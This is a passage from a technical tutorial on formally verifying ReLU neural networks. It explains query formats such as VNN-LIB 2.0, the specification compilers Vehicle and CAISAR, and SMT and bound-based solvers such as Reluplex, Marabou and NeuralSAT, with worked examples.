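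Rounding usually breaks exact equalities. For example, (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) should equal 2·x1. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and let x1 = 0.993 and x2 = 0.011. The sum x1 + x2 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the difference x1 − x2 is 0.982. Adding these two results gives 1.982, which rounds to 1.98, but 2·x1 is 1.986, which rounds to 1.99. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the same kind of error appears in later digits. Training also doesn't force the weights to satisfy an equation exactly.

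Engineers therefore replace y = 2·x1 with |y − 2·x1| ≤ ε for a small tolerance ε. The two queries then contain y > 2·x1 + ε and y < 2·x1 − ε. The tolerance should be larger than any rounding error and smaller than any difference that matters to the system. If no ε meets both conditions, the property is too sensitive for the network's arithmetic.

### Comparing two copies of a network

N also satisfies N(x1, x2) = N(x1, −x2), because changing the sign of x2 only swaps its two hidden units. Like monotonicity over a whole region, this property needs two copies of the network in the query. One copy has inputs x1 and x2 and output y, and the other has inputs u1 and u2 and output v, with u1 = x1 and u2 = −x2.

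The negation y ≠ v would normally give two queries, y > v and y < v. One is enough here, because swapping the copies turns any solution with y > v into one with y < v. The equality also holds under rounding, since both copies add the same two rounded numbers in opposite orders.

Several useful properties have this structure:

| Property | Link between the inputs | Violation to search for |
|---|---|---|
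| Symmetry in x2 | u1 = x1 and u2 = −x2 | y ≠ v |
| Monotonicity in x1 | x1 ≤ u1 and x2 = u2 | y > v |
| Similar outputs for nearby inputs, everywhere | every \|xi − ui\| ≤ δ | \|y − v\| > ε |
| Near-equivalence of two networks | u1 = x1 and u2 = x2 | \|y − v\| > ε |

The third row is what *Reluplex* calls global adversarial robustness. It is harder to prove than local robustness because the query contains twice as many ReLUs and has no small input region to narrow the search.

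In the last row, the second network has different weights. Engineers often compress a network before putting it on a small device, by quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) or pruning (removing connections or whole units). Li and Li speed up the verification of a compressed network by reusing parts of the original network's proof. They check the same P and Q on both networks, not whether the two networks agree.

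Two compressed versions of N show that a network can be nearly equivalent to N and violate y ≤ 2, or satisfy y ≤ 2 and be far from equivalent. Quantization might change one weight from 1 to 0.9, giving ReLU(x1 + 0.9·x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). This never differs from N by more than 0.1, but it returns 2.1 at (1, −1), which violates y ≤ 2. Pruning the second hidden unit leaves ReLU(x1 + x2), which satisfies y ≤ 2 but returns 0 at (1, −1), where N returns 2. Near-equivalence still guarantees a weaker bound, because if N never exceeds 2 and the outputs differ by at most 0.1, the compressed network never exceeds 2.1.

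When comparing two networks that each make a choice, engineers may care only that the choices match. For two ACAS Xu networks, the advisories differ if the first network selects advisory i and the second selects advisory j, with i ≠ j. There are 5 · 4 = 20 such pairs (i, j), and each gives a query with eight inequalities on the scores.

### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its defects

Most verifiers read queries in the VNN-LIB format. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes its first version as a combination of two existing standards. It stores the network in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and writes the property in the notation of SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. In the competition's files, the inputs are named X_0, X_1 and so on, and the outputs are named Y_0, Y_1 and so on.

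Demarchi and colleagues use the example of a network for adaptive cruise control that reads the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between them. For speeds from 0 to 50, relative speeds from −50 to 50 and distances from 0 to 150, its acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. (The sentence explaining the formula gives −1 to 3, a kind of error that a solver cannot detect.) They present the output limits as the safe zone, but a VNN-COMP tool given these limits would search for an acceptable acceleration, so it needs the negation, Y_0 < −3 or Y_0 > 1.

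Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four defects of version 1.0:

- It had no formal syntax, so tools accepted mutually incompatible variants.
- It could describe only one network with one input and one output tensor (an array of numbers), which ruled out the two-copy properties above unless someone merged the copies into one file first.
- It had no number types, so a query could not specify whether the solver should reason about floating-point numbers or exact real numbers.
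- It had no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of the question that a query asks. Nobody could therefore prove that a tool answers it correctly.

Researchers disagree even about what version 1.0 could express. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues say both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Without a formal grammar, it is hard to tell who is right.

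### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, together with free software libraries for reading and checking queries. A file gives the version number, declares one or more networks and then lists assertions. Below the version line, the query for N(x1, x2) = N(x1, −x2) looks like this:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
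  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network M
  (equal-to N)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] (- X[1])))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

Operators come before their arguments. Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The last line encodes the violation. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would be `(assert (> Y[0] (+ V[0] 0.001)))`.

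The `equal-to` line declares that M and N are the same model file. The `isomorphic-to` line is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as an original and its quantized version. Either line lets a solver reuse what it derives about one network, such as bounds on the values of its units, when analyzing the other. An equivalence query can also omit both lines, and must do so when pruning has changed the structure.

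A query can also constrain values inside the network, using `declare-hidden` and the value's name in the ONNX file. For instance, an engineer could ask whether N can return more than 1 while its first hidden unit returns 0, which happens at the input (1, −1). The solver matches inputs and outputs by their order, so a query still works if they are renamed when the model is exported again, but it breaks if a hidden value it uses is renamed.

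Every variable has a number type, and the format does not convert between types, so a query cannot compare a float32 variable with a float64 variable. With float32, the query is about the network as it runs on 32-bit floating-point numbers. The type `real`, used above, explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, which many solvers have always done without such permission. A user who chooses `real` accepts that rounding may invalidate the result.

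The formal semantics defines a query as satisfiable exactly when some choice of inputs makes every assertion true. This settles the cruise control ambiguity, since a solver given a file that lists safe accelerations searches for a safe acceleration. Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, so that a computer could check its consistency.

A query refers to an ONNX file, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Version 2.0 therefore lists what a model format must define, such as its number types and the function each model computes, and builds everything else on that list. So the meaning of a query is only as precise as the meaning of the model file, which for now depends on informal documentation.

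All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions. Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 problems each, existed only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, one concerns monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, one compares ACAS Xu networks of the same structure, one uses a nonlinear condition for adaptive cruise control, and one has a network with several kinds of input. These four make up 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems, so version 1.0 could still express most of them. According to Ladner and colleagues, tools handled most version 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

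### Building the constraint into the network

Before version 2.0, engineers who could not express a condition in the query often moved it into the network. *Reluplex*, for example, defines a property as linear constraints on the inputs together with linear constraints on the outputs. The condition y > 2·x1 involves both an input and an output, so an engineer can add an output d = y − 2·x1 to the network and query d > 0 instead. The extra output requires x1 to reach the last layer, either through a connection that skips the hidden layer or through two more hidden units that compute ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1), since x1 = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1).

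The LinearizeNN benchmark, which contains the taxiing controller from the previous section, uses this method because its output condition depends on the input. The benchmark adds a skip connection and a linear layer because of the limits of VNN-LIB.

The network in the ml4acopf benchmark predicts how to run a power grid at low cost, and its prediction has to respect physical constraints that involve squares, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the designers extended the network with a component that calculates how badly the prediction violates each constraint. The query then only has to compare these violations with a threshold, but the network becomes much harder to analyse.

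Version 2.0 makes the LinearizeNN construction unnecessary, but ml4acopf still needs its extra component because the new format supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication. When engineers add layers this way, the file they verify differs from the one they deploy. A mistake in the added layers has the same effect as a mistake in the property, but is harder to spot among the weights.

### Languages that generate the queries

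Writing solver queries by hand is tedious and error-prone. Specification languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let an engineer write a readable property, which a compiler then translates into queries. In Vehicle, `forall x . f x ! 0 >= 0.5` means that the first output of network f is at least 0.5 for every input.

Vehicle's compiler, described in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024), turns "for every x, Q" into a search for an x that violates Q. It negates Q and pushes the negation inwards until only flipped inequalities remain. It then replaces each use of a network with fresh input and output variables. Finally, it removes the engineer's own variables, because VNN-LIB allows only the inputs and outputs of networks.

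That last step lets engineers write ACAS Xu properties in feet and radians instead of converting the thresholds by hand. The engineer states once how to calculate the network's input x from the distance ρ. The compiler solves that equation for ρ, giving ρ = 60,261·x + 19,791.091, and substitutes the result into every condition on ρ.

Solving such equations one number at a time would be too slow for large inputs, so the compiler first tries to eliminate a whole image or vector in one step. In tests with up to 6,000 inputs, its running time grew linearly with the number of inputs. It also merges copies of a network when it can show that their inputs are equal, because each unnecessary copy can greatly increase the solver's work. It translated all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

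The compiler also keeps a plan for combining the answers, because a property may need some queries to be unsatisfiable and others to be satisfiable. For example, to prove that N never exceeds 2 but does exceed 1.5 for some input, the solver must find the first query unsatisfiable and the second satisfiable. The Vehicle manual page *Verifying a specification* describes how the tool reconstructs the verdict on the original property and converts any solution back into the engineer's variables. Vehicle also stores fingerprints of the network files so that a later check can detect whether a network has changed since the proof.

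Some properties cannot be written as queries. "For every value v between 0 and 2, some input makes N return v" is true, but it places "there is" inside "for every". Its negation says that some v is not produced by any input, and running the network once cannot confirm this for a proposed v. Vehicle rejects such properties, including those where both quantifiers look the same but a "not" changes one of them. According to the manual, the engineer's variables must also appear linearly. The newer compiler accepts nonlinear conditions on them, but few solvers can decide the resulting queries.

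CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for verifying ordinary programs. Daggitt and colleagues criticise earlier specification languages, including CAISAR, for allowing only one use of one network per property, but according to its change log (CAISAR, 2024), CAISAR has supported several networks at once, including one network feeding another, since version 2.0 of June 2024. For certain patterns, CAISAR does this by generating a new ONNX file that contains parts of the specification, which automates the workaround from the power-grid and taxiing benchmarks. Version 2.0 also includes a rewritten ACAS Xu example with explicit functions for scaling the inputs and outputs.

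Using a compiler adds another program that has to be correct. Daggitt and colleagues argue that each step of their compiler preserves the meaning of the specification, but leave a formal proof to future work. Vehicle can print the queries it generates, so an engineer can at least compare a few with a negation worked out by hand.

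## Deciding a query with an SMT solver

An SMT solver decides a query by splitting it into cases that contain only linear conditions. Each ReLU unit has two possible states, so even a small network has a huge number of cases, and a solver is useful only if it can skip nearly all of them.

### Encoding the network

The solver needs the network as a list of conditions. Each hidden unit gets two variables, z for its weighted sum and h for its output. The small network N from the first section becomes:

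- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 + h2

Only the middle line is nonlinear. Each ReLU is either on, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or off, with z < 0 and h = 0. In SMT-LIB notation, this choice is an if-then-else: `(assert (= h (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))`. The condition for "off" can also be written as z ≤ 0, because both cases give h = 0 when z = 0.

Once every unit has a state, the query is a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities that must all hold at once. Linear programs usually also have a quantity to maximise, but here the solver only has to check whether a solution exists, which it can do quickly.

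### The four cases for N

Suppose the property is that y stays below 2.5. The query adds y ≥ 2.5 to the conditions above, along with the input ranges −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. N has two hidden units and therefore four on/off patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Added conditions | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, at (1, 0) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
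| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four linear programs has a solution. With both units on, for example, y ≥ 2.5 would require x1 ≥ 1.25, but x1 is at most 1. Every input belongs to at least one pattern, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If the query had required y ≥ 1.5, the solver could have stopped at the top row and returned (1, 0) as a counterexample.

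This method is sound and complete for any ReLU network, but each extra unit doubles the number of patterns. Ten units have 1,024 patterns, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2^300, or about 10^90.

### Why some queries stay hard

A better algorithm can avoid most of these cases on many queries, but probably not on all of them, because Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding such queries is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. These are the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, because a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

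The proof translates Boolean satisfiability into a query about a network. Boolean satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts, and every clause needs at least one true part. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

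(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

They also show how to build a network with a single hidden layer for any such formula. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one ReLU unit that returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

- ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2)
- ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1)
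- ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)

The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which mean neither true nor false. To rule this out, two more units per input compute ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), the distance of x from 1/2. This distance is at most 1/2 and equals 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1. The network's output y is the sum of the four distances minus the outputs of the three clause units, so y reaches 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

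The query y = 2 has a solution exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Setting X1 and X2 to true and the other variables to false gives y = 2, so the formula is satisfiable. Setting all the variables to false violates the top clause and gives y = 1.

A fast algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and one output would therefore also solve 3-SAT. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

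Sälzer and Lange also found two gaps in the 2017 proof. First, Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a very small ε, but x = 0.5 also satisfies this condition, since it gives 0. Second, to show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues propose guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. This is quick only if the counterexample doesn't need an enormous number of digits, which they don't show. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off, then solve a linear program. The theorem still holds with these repairs.

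Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Verifying a network that reads large images but has only ten ReLU units whose state is uncertain takes at most 1,024 linear programs.

### Proposing cases and learning from conflicts

Most SMT solvers search through the cases with a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL is a method for Boolean formulas, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic. A Boolean search assigns on/off states to some of the units, and an arithmetic solver checks whether the linear conditions can all be true given those states. If they can't, the SMT solver can discard every pattern that contains those states without checking each one.

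The solver also works out which of its choices caused the contradiction and records them, so that it never makes the same combination again. Such a record is a conflict clause. For N and the query y ≥ 2.5, the search could go as follows:

1. The solver sets unit 1 on and unit 2 off, and the linear program has no solution. It then drops its choice for unit 1 and checks again. In either state h1 is at most 2, and h2 is 0, so y still cannot reach 2.5. The solver records that unit 2 must be on.
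2. It keeps unit 2 on and sets unit 1 on. Now y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so unit 1 must be off.
3. With unit 1 off and unit 2 on, y = x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. The solver has no choice left to undo, so the query is unsatisfiable.

This saves no work on N, because the extra check in step 1 takes as much work as the case it avoids. On a network with 300 units, however, a single conflict clause involving only ten of them rules out 2^290 patterns.

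Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* that such clauses are safe to add. If a set of choices contradicts the linear conditions, any counterexample must differ from at least one of those choices. Shorter clauses exclude more patterns, so Li and Li remove choices until every remaining one is necessary for the contradiction. They call the result a minimal unsat core. They reuse these cores for a compressed network, and if a core is still contradictory there, they skip the corresponding part of the search.

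Knowing the cause of a conflict also lets the solver backtrack further. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a solver makes eight nested choices and then finds a contradiction that was already unavoidable after the fifth. It can undo choices eight, seven and six without trying their alternatives.

General SMT solvers have all of this machinery and can in principle decide any ReLU query. In the earliest attempts to use them on networks, published in 2010 and 2012, Pulina and Tacchella replaced the networks' smooth activation functions with piecewise linear ones and passed the result to existing SMT solvers. According to *Reluplex*, this approach could handle networks with at most 20 hidden units.

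### Reluplex

Two solvers from 2017, Planet by Rüdiger Ehlers and Reluplex by Katz and colleagues, build ReLU directly into the arithmetic solver. The arithmetic solver triggers a split into on and off cases when it needs one, instead of all the on/off choices going to the Boolean search at the start.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and adjusts the values until all conditions are true. Each equation has an extra variable that measures its error and must return to 0. The solver can change some variables freely and calculates the others from them. Changing a free variable is called an update. If a calculated variable is outside its bounds, the solver swaps it with a free one, which is called a pivot, and can then adjust it. If no free variable can change in a way that helps, the conditions contradict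 each other. For example, when both units of N are on, y = 2·x1 has to rise to 2.5, but x1 cannot go above 1.

Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds. Reluplex extends this to the constraint h = ReLU(z). If z is 0 and h is 0.5, the solver can fix the violation by raising z to 0.5 or lowering h to 0.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden units. The equations are z1 = x, z2 = −x and y = h1 + h2. (They describe the output as always equal to the input, but these equations give |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative.) The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0:

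| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ h1 + h2 |
| raise h1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 ≠ ReLU(z1) |
| raise z1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z1 ≠ x |
| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z2 ≠ −x |
| lower z2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

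The solver has found the solution x = 0.5, y = 0.5 without splitting into cases. Raising z1 repairs a broken ReLU pair, and the other steps are ordinary simplex.

Repairing one pair can break another, so the solver could keep repairing pairs forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on a pair once it has needed five repairs. In one branch the unit is on, so z gets a lower bound of 0, and in the other it is off, so z gets an upper bound of 0.

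Each split also narrows the range of other variables. If the solver can show that a unit's weighted sum is always positive, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the units often removed the need to split on the rest.

SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions. Katz and colleagues considered this too slow for the millions of pivots that a large network can require, so Reluplex uses floating-point numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it measures the accumulated rounding error and, if the error exceeds 10^−6, recalculates its equations from the originals. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

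### The 2017 experiment

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers. They used two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each checking whether one output could reach a given value, and limited each query to four hours.

Four of the other solvers were SMT solvers. The fifth, Gurobi, solves mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Such a program can express a ReLU with a switch t that is 1 for on and 0 for off:

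- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ M·t and h ≤ z + M·(1 − t)

With t = 1, these conditions force h = z, and with t = 0 they force h = 0. M must be at least the largest absolute value z can take. For N, M = 2 is enough.

| Solver | Type | Queries solved (of 8) | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT | SMT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
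| Gurobi | mixed-integer | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU pairs | 8 | 2 to 93 |

Gurobi was fast when it did not have to split but otherwise ran out of time. Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' results on exact arithmetic and the lack of built-in support for ReLU. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison shows how quickly the solvers found solutions but not how well they could prove that none exists.

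Both were tested on the ten ACAS Xu properties, four of which have not come up so far. φ6 and φ10 require "clear of conflict" for distant intruders, and φ7 forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. φ9 requires a strong left turn for a nearby intruder even though the previous advisory was "weak right".

| Property | Networks | Holds | Violated | Timed out | Hours, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
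| φ1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| φ2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| φ3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| φ4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| φ5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| φ6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| φ7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| φ8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| φ9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| φ10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Reluplex decided 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network in a little over ten days of running time. The time depended heavily on the property. φ3 took about 11 minutes per network on average, while the networks on which Reluplex proved φ1 took about 2.7 hours each. This is probably because φ3 covers a narrow range of distances and angles, which leaves fewer units that could be either active or inactive, while φ1 allows the intruder to be in any direction. φ7, the only property for which Reluplex reached no verdict, covers nearly every possible encounter.

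For φ1, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2^300 patterns. Its deepest search, for φ8, had 69 nested splits, well below 300.

The networks were an order of magnitude larger than any that earlier methods had verified, but they are still very small compared with image-recognition networks. Needing a day of computing for one property of one network made it impractical to verify much larger networks.

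### Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. It still splits units into on and off cases, but within each case it runs a procedure called DeepSoI, where "SoI" stands for "sum of infeasibilities".

DeepSoI adds up the errors of all the ReLUs at the current values and searches for values that reduce the total to 0. If the linear conditions guarantee h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, a ReLU is exact when h or h − z equals 0, so the smaller of the two can be used as its error. For N and y ≥ 2.5, the input (1, 0) makes both weighted sums equal to 1. With h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 1, the output is 2.5 and the total error is 0.5. No other values give a smaller total, so the query has no solution.

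The procedure changes the values partly at random, so failing to reach 0 within some number of attempts does not prove that 0 is unreachable. After such a failure, the solver splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure.

Marabou 2.0 also makes splitting faster. Before the search starts, it introduces a variable a = h − z with a ≥ 0 for each ReLU. It can then switch a unit on by setting the upper bound of a to 0, without adding an equation. A new equation would force the simplex engine to rebuild its whole table, and avoiding this cut the engine's running time by more than half. At every stage of the search, Marabou also estimates bounds on the values of all units, using methods that the next section explains.

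Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries from four applications, with one processor core and an hour per query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. These figures reflect the combined effect of all the changes, not DeepSoI alone.

Users can also add their own conditions through a Python interface, which helps when a system does not fit the usual file formats. One group used this to check whether cluster users could get a job scheduled earlier by Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, by misstating the resources the job needs. Marabou proved that they could not for most of the job profiles the group examined, and found violations for some others.

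Marabou 2.0 did not learn conflict clauses. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds clause learning by connecting Marabou to CaDiCaL, an established solver for Boolean formulas. It derives each clause from the proof that a case is impossible, so the solver does not have to find the clause by dropping choices one at a time and checking again.

Their example has inputs i1, i2 and i3 between 0 and 1, weighted sums z1 = i1 − i2 and z2 = 2·i2 + i3, and output o = h2 − h1. The query asks for o ≤ −2. With the extra variables a1 = h1 − z1 and a2 = h2 − z2, the network's equations combine into

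i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0.

If unit 1 is on, a1 is 0. The left side is then at most 1 − 2 = −1, because i1 is at most 1, o is at most −2, and i2, i3 and a2 cannot be negative. It can't equal 0, so this case is impossible. Only the bound a1 ≤ 0 comes from a choice, so the solver can record that unit 1 must be off, regardless of the state of unit 2.

### NeuralSAT

Planet and Reluplex moved the on/off choices into the arithmetic solver to avoid an explosion of cases in the Boolean search. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this gave up too much of the benefit of clause learning, which makes modern SMT solvers effective on large problems. Their own solver, NeuralSAT, returns the on/off choices to the Boolean search. To keep the number of cases manageable, its arithmetic solver combines linear programming with quick estimates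 of the network's bounds.

Duong and colleagues work through a network with two hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = −h1 + h2 − 1

The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, and the property is y ≤ 0, so the query is whether any such inputs give y > 0.

| Units with a known state | Bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | y ≤ 1 | a violation is possible, so try unit 2 off |
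| unit 2 off | y ≤ −1 | contradiction, so record that unit 2 is on |
| unit 2 on | y ≤ 0.5 | the weighted sum of unit 1 is at least 0.5, so it is on too |
| both on | y ≤ −0.5 | contradiction with no choice left to undo: unsatisfiable |

NeuralSAT made one guess and derived everything else. It never tried the case where unit 1 is off, because the bounds had already ruled that out. SMT researchers call this kind of deduction theory propagation.

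On larger networks, an unlucky early choice can trap the solver in an unproductive part of the search. NeuralSAT therefore restarts after a set number of cases or a set time, for example 300 cases or 50 seconds, and chooses units in a different order. It keeps its conflict clauses, which hold for the query in any order, so a restart doesn't lose everything learned so far. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems verified on one difficult benchmark by 53%. NeuralSAT also clearly outperformed Marabou in their tests, although those tests predate Marabou 2.0. NeuralSAT's developers still enter it in the annual competition, while Marabou is not among the 2026 entrants that Ladner and colleagues list.

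### Smooth activation functions

All of these methods rely on ReLU having two linear cases. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has no straight pieces, so no finite list of linear cases describes it exactly. Tanh, another common activation function, also has no straight pieces. A query about a network with sigmoid or tanh units is therefore not a problem in linear arithmetic.

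A solver can still enclose the curve between straight lines and tighten the enclosure where it is too loose. Pulina and Tacchella already refined their approximations this way when a supposed counterexample turned out to be false. Marabou 2.0 uses a related method, incremental linearization, for sigmoid and tanh.

Suppose a network has one sigmoid unit and a direct connection from input to output, so that y = σ(x) − 0.2·x, for x between 0 and 4. The query is y ≥ 0.6. The solver might start with only the bounds σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(4) ≈ 0.982 on h, the output of the unit. It could then return the candidate x = 0 and h = 0.982, which would give y = 0.982. But σ(0) is 0.5, so the candidate is not a real solution.

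To exclude it, the solver adds the tangent to the curve at x = 0. For positive x, the sigmoid bends downwards and stays below its tangents, so the network satisfies h ≤ 0.5 + 0.25·x. The linear conditions now limit y to at most about 0.596, where the tangent reaches 0.982. The query y ≥ 0.6 is therefore unsatisfiable, and the property y < 0.6 holds.

The true maximum of y is about 0.531, so proving a property such as y < 0.55 would need more tangents. If a property's threshold is exactly the true maximum, adding tangents may never settle the query, because every finite set of them can leave a small gap above the curve. Counterexamples are easier to handle, since the solver can check each one by running the network.

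Marabou 2.0 supports this refinement only for sigmoid and tanh. For other functions that are not piecewise linear, it uses a fixed enclosure, so it may fail to reach a verdict. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN handles a wider range of nonlinear functions by branch and bound, which splits a query into smaller cases and computes new bounds for each.

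## Using output bounds to verify larger networks

A verifier can prove y ≤ 3.5 without computing exactly which outputs the network can produce, by finding an upper bound on y that holds for every allowed input and is no greater than 3.5. Modern verifiers calculate such bounds with little computation, so they can answer many queries without splitting into cases, and most others with far fewer cases than there are on/off patterns.

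### Three bounds on N

The small network N computes y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, and both inputs are between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y is 2.

The simplest bound comes from interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with its range. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This takes little more computation than running the network. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs. Reaching y = 4 would require both to equal 2, but their sum is 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2.

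A linear relaxation keeps that information. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ ½(z + 2). Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ ½(x1 + x2 + 2) + ½(x1 − x2 + 2) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x2 cancels, which could not happen with intervals. The line and the constraints ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z enclose the graph of ReLU in a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation.

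The bound of 3 is enough to prove y ≤ 3.5 without checking any cases, but not to prove y ≤ 2.5, which is also true.

### Splitting when the bound is too loose

Branch and bound splits a query into cases, calculates a new bound for each and discards every case whose bound already proves the property. For y ≤ 2.5, a verifier could proceed like this:

| Case | Bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| all inputs | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | split on unit 1 |
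| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | ½(x1 − x2 + 2) ≤ 2 | discard |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + ½(x1 − x2 + 2) ≤ 3 | split on unit 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | discard |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | discard |

Three cases suffice, compared with four in the exhaustive solution of the previous section. The saving is much larger on bigger networks.

Only units whose weighted sum can have either sign, called unstable units, need splitting. Tighter bounds on the hidden units bring the lines closer to the ReLU and make some units stable, so fewer need splitting.

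### Propagating linear bounds backwards

CROWN generalizes the calculation on N. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan.

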